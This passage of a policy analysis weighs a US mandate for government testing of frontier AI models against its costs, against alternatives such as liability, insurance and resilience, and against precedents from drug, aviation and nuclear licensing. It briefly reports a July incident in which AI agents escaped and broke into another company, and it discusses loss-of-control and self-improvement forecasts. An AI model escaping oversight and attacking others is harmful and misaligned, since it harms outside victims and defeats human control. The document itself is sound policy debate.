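If OpenAI had to stop work on each successor during the wait, the seven delays would add up to 315 days, which is longer than the eight-month lead, and GPT-5.6 would not have appeared until May 2027. No bill requires such a stop, but a ban on using untested models internally could have some of the same effect, because developers use their models to write software and run experiments for the next ones. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to choose between a rule that covers only releases, which would reduce the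 lead less but would have missed the July attack, and a rule that covers internal use, which might have caught the attack but could slow research.

The added delay could be shorter than 45 days. OpenAI said it spent multiple weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch. If three of those weeks had overlapped with the government's tests, the wait would have added only 24 days. Congress could also let the armed forces and cyber defenders use a model during the wait, so that it would mainly delay ordinary sales. Those sales still matter to the race, because they pay for research and foreign customers who tire of waiting can choose Chinese models.

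### Other objections

One argument against a mandate is that the government has too few experts and too little money to test every model properly. If five companies each released a model every 54 days, the government would receive about 34 a year. If it had 45 days to test each one, it would be testing about four at any time. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million, so it could spend less than $300,000 on each model. Without more money, a mandate would lead to either superficial tests or a queue. The government could charge developers, as the American drug regulator does, and a fee of $4 million per model would raise about $136 million a year. Hiring experts would be harder than raising money, because AI companies can pay much more than the government does.

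*Political misuse.* Officials who can withhold approval could use that power to punish a company that criticises them or to demand changes to a model's political answers. The California court found that the government had already punished Anthropic for its public criticism. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cites the case as an example of excessive government control. It also describes how the government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

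Supporters can answer that officials did all this to Anthropic without a licensing law. A statute with public criteria, written reasons and quick court review could leave officials less room to retaliate than they have now. It would also have to limit their existing powers, or they could keep using whichever power gave the company the least protection.

A mandate could give large firms an advantage. A $5 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The bill is small, though, compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. The 45-day wait is a bigger problem for newcomers, because an established company can keep selling its older models while a start-up with one product earns nothing. Congress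 could reduce this problem by having newcomers tested first.

The Knight essay argues that the public can get near-frontier abilities within a few months at most. It warns that officials would need ever stricter controls, including on open-weight models, to keep those abilities from attackers. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with open models it ran itself, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models weakens security.

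Still, the same essay accepts that well-run voluntary testing could give defenders more time to prepare. How much this helps depends on how quickly they fix security holes. A bank with an automatic update system might fix most of its holes within 45 days, while a small water utility might fix none.

Testing can give false assurance, because a model that passes can still fail badly in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital program from the company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital would learn even less about such failures from a government test of hacking ability. Officials could limit this false assurance by publishing what they did and did not test, though a salesman could still describe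 a model as "government tested".

### Whether national security is the right ground

Basing a testing law on national security has three practical advantages. Judges give officials more latitude on security matters, as the Washington court did in the Anthropic case. Testers can keep weapons questions secret. The government can also act within hours, as it did with the export restriction in June. These advantages matter for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because ordinary public rule-making takes months or years and would have to explain the danger in detail.

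The arguments for a national-security mandate apply much less to a bank's loan model or a utility's demand forecaster, where the likely failures are mundane. Someone refused a loan needs a true reason that a court can examine, which a classified test cannot provide. A town whose water gets the wrong dose of chlorine needs public records of what the utility tested.

Putting security agencies in charge could also draw money and attention away from these ordinary problems. In 2026 the government set up a classified review of models' hacking ability, while bank supervisors removed generative AI from their main guidance on models. As far as anyone knows, the first decision did not cause the second, but a lending model now gets a less formal check than a hacking model does. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of escaping superintelligent entities misdirects public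 concern and distorts the law. The July attack is hard to square with this view, because agents did escape and break into another company. Sinha's warning applies better to lenders and utilities, whose customers are more likely to be harmed by a bad prediction than by a rogue agent.

Senators may still find a security bill easier to pass. Hawley and Blumenthal asked in their letter for action on "rogue AI agent swarms", and a letter about errors in credit scoring would probably have attracted less attention. Congress could use the security argument to justify testing models for risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and leave reliability and fairness to public rules under the agencies that already supervise banks and utilities. Even for the security tests, only the questions and some results need to be secret. Officials could publish which abilities they test, how companies can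 appeal and how often models fail.

### What the public wants

Americans strongly favour some form of compulsory standard. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026. A large majority wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. Twin Cities News Talk's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reported that another poll, in June, found 68% support for a formal review of advanced models.

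Yet 69% of the people in the Quinnipiac poll also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the results do not show whether they would choose that or independent safety benchmarks if the two conflicted. "Independent safety benchmarks" could also mean anything from a private company's audit to a government licence, so the poll gives little guidance on which bill to pass. Respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Their concern is closer to the reasoning behind tests for hacking and weapons than to the warnings about loss of control that dominated the autumn's debate.

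### Alternatives to a mandate

*Liability* would let developers release any model they liked but make them pay for the harm it caused. The Senate negotiators' duty of care was partly a liability rule, and Senator Blackburn has proposed new ones. Liability works well for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. A utility that bought a faulty dosing model could probably show what went wrong and sue its supplier. Victims of a cyberattack would have more trouble, because they would have to prove which model the attacker used and that the attack would have failed without it.

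*Compulsory insurance* would cover damages that a developer could not pay itself. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed combining it with punitive damages for harms that nearly became catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the risks they took. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that tested hacking agents without live monitoring, and could change its terms faster than Congress could change a law. But insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident's costs exceed that coverage. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. In return, Congress limited the industry's liability, so the public would bear some of the cost of a larger accident.

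The September accord, Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act all include independent verifiers. They could supply expertise that the government lacks, and companies would find it harder to accuse them of political motives. But somebody has to decide who is qualified and make companies hire them, so verifiers are mostly a way of carrying out a mandate rather than a substitute for one. The accord, which lacks such a mandate, lets each company choose its own auditor and keep the findings private.

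Sector regulators could judge each use of a model instead of the model itself. The British government chose this approach in 2023, when it asked existing regulators to apply common principles to AI in their own fields. A bank supervisor can recognise a bad loan and already has inspectors in the bank. Sector regulation would deal with most of the ordinary failures in lending and utilities, but it would not stop a criminal from using a model outside any regulator's oversight.

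*Resilience* means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them, whichever model the attacker has. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to stay widely available, so they have less confidence in keeping strong models away from attackers. The Knight essay lists measures such as paying researchers to report flaws, using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It notes that defenders survived earlier advances in tools that find flaws automatically because they had the same tools as the attackers.

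The essay also considers government intervention extraordinary, and so in need of stronger justification, to the extent that it restricts people before any harm is demonstrated, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export restriction did all three. A testing law passed by Congress would do at most the first two, and the July attack has weakened both of those objections, because an outsider has now been harmed and the models that caused the harm were the developer's own.

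Critics of the resilience view think that AI will soon overwhelm such defences. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that the resilience camp's assumptions about its limits no longer matter. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are trying to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. This is some evidence against rapid self-improvement for now, but basing a law on it would be risky because stronger models arrive every couple of months. If the forecast is right, testing models inside AI companies matters more than hardening infrastructure such as waterworks.

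Resilience also has a political problem. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of resilience are spread widely while the costs fall on a few organisations, so nobody invests enough. A water utility that replaces its default passwords, for example, pays the whole cost, while part of the benefit goes to its neighbours and customers. The EPA tried to require cybersecurity assessments of water systems in 2023 but withdrew the requirement after legal challenges. A serious resilience policy might therefore need mandates too, but on thousands of utilities instead of a handful of AI developers. Resilience is still worth funding, whatever Congress does about testing, because it also protects against attackers who use foreign models or no AI at all.

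### Evidence from drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with other dangerous products that need approval. The comparison with drugs has the best evidence on both sides. In the early 1960s an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, very few of them in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman later found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half and that patients lost more than they gained. Other researchers have attributed part of the fall to causes unrelated to the law.

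Drug companies began paying fees for reviews in 1992, which let the regulator hire more staff and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. If AI resembles drugs in this respect, the testers' budget matters about as much as their legal powers. But a standard drug review takes about ten months, and OpenAI would release five or six models in that time. A trial can also measure whether a drug helps, because the drug treats a stated illness and stays the same after approval, but nobody can run a comparable trial on everything a general-purpose model might do.

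Aviation shows how much safer a regulated technology can become. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Approval of new designs explains only part of the improvement, because airlines also learned from accident investigations, incident reports and better training. The approval process also failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and did not fully understand a new control system that could push the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. Congress would take a similar risk if it let AI developers run the decisive tests on their own models.

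Nuclear licensing has been the most expensive of the three. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million preparing a small reactor design for review and received certification six years after applying. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation from an American commercial reactor, which suggests that the plants are safe but not that every requirement was necessary. Licensing also did less visible harm, because utilities that could not build reactors burned more coal, and the pollution killed people.

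Engineers can estimate how often a nuclear reactor's pumps and valves fail and combine those rates, which lets regulators check whether severe core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years of operation. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so an AI licensing authority could demand the same level of safety but could not calculate whether a model met it.
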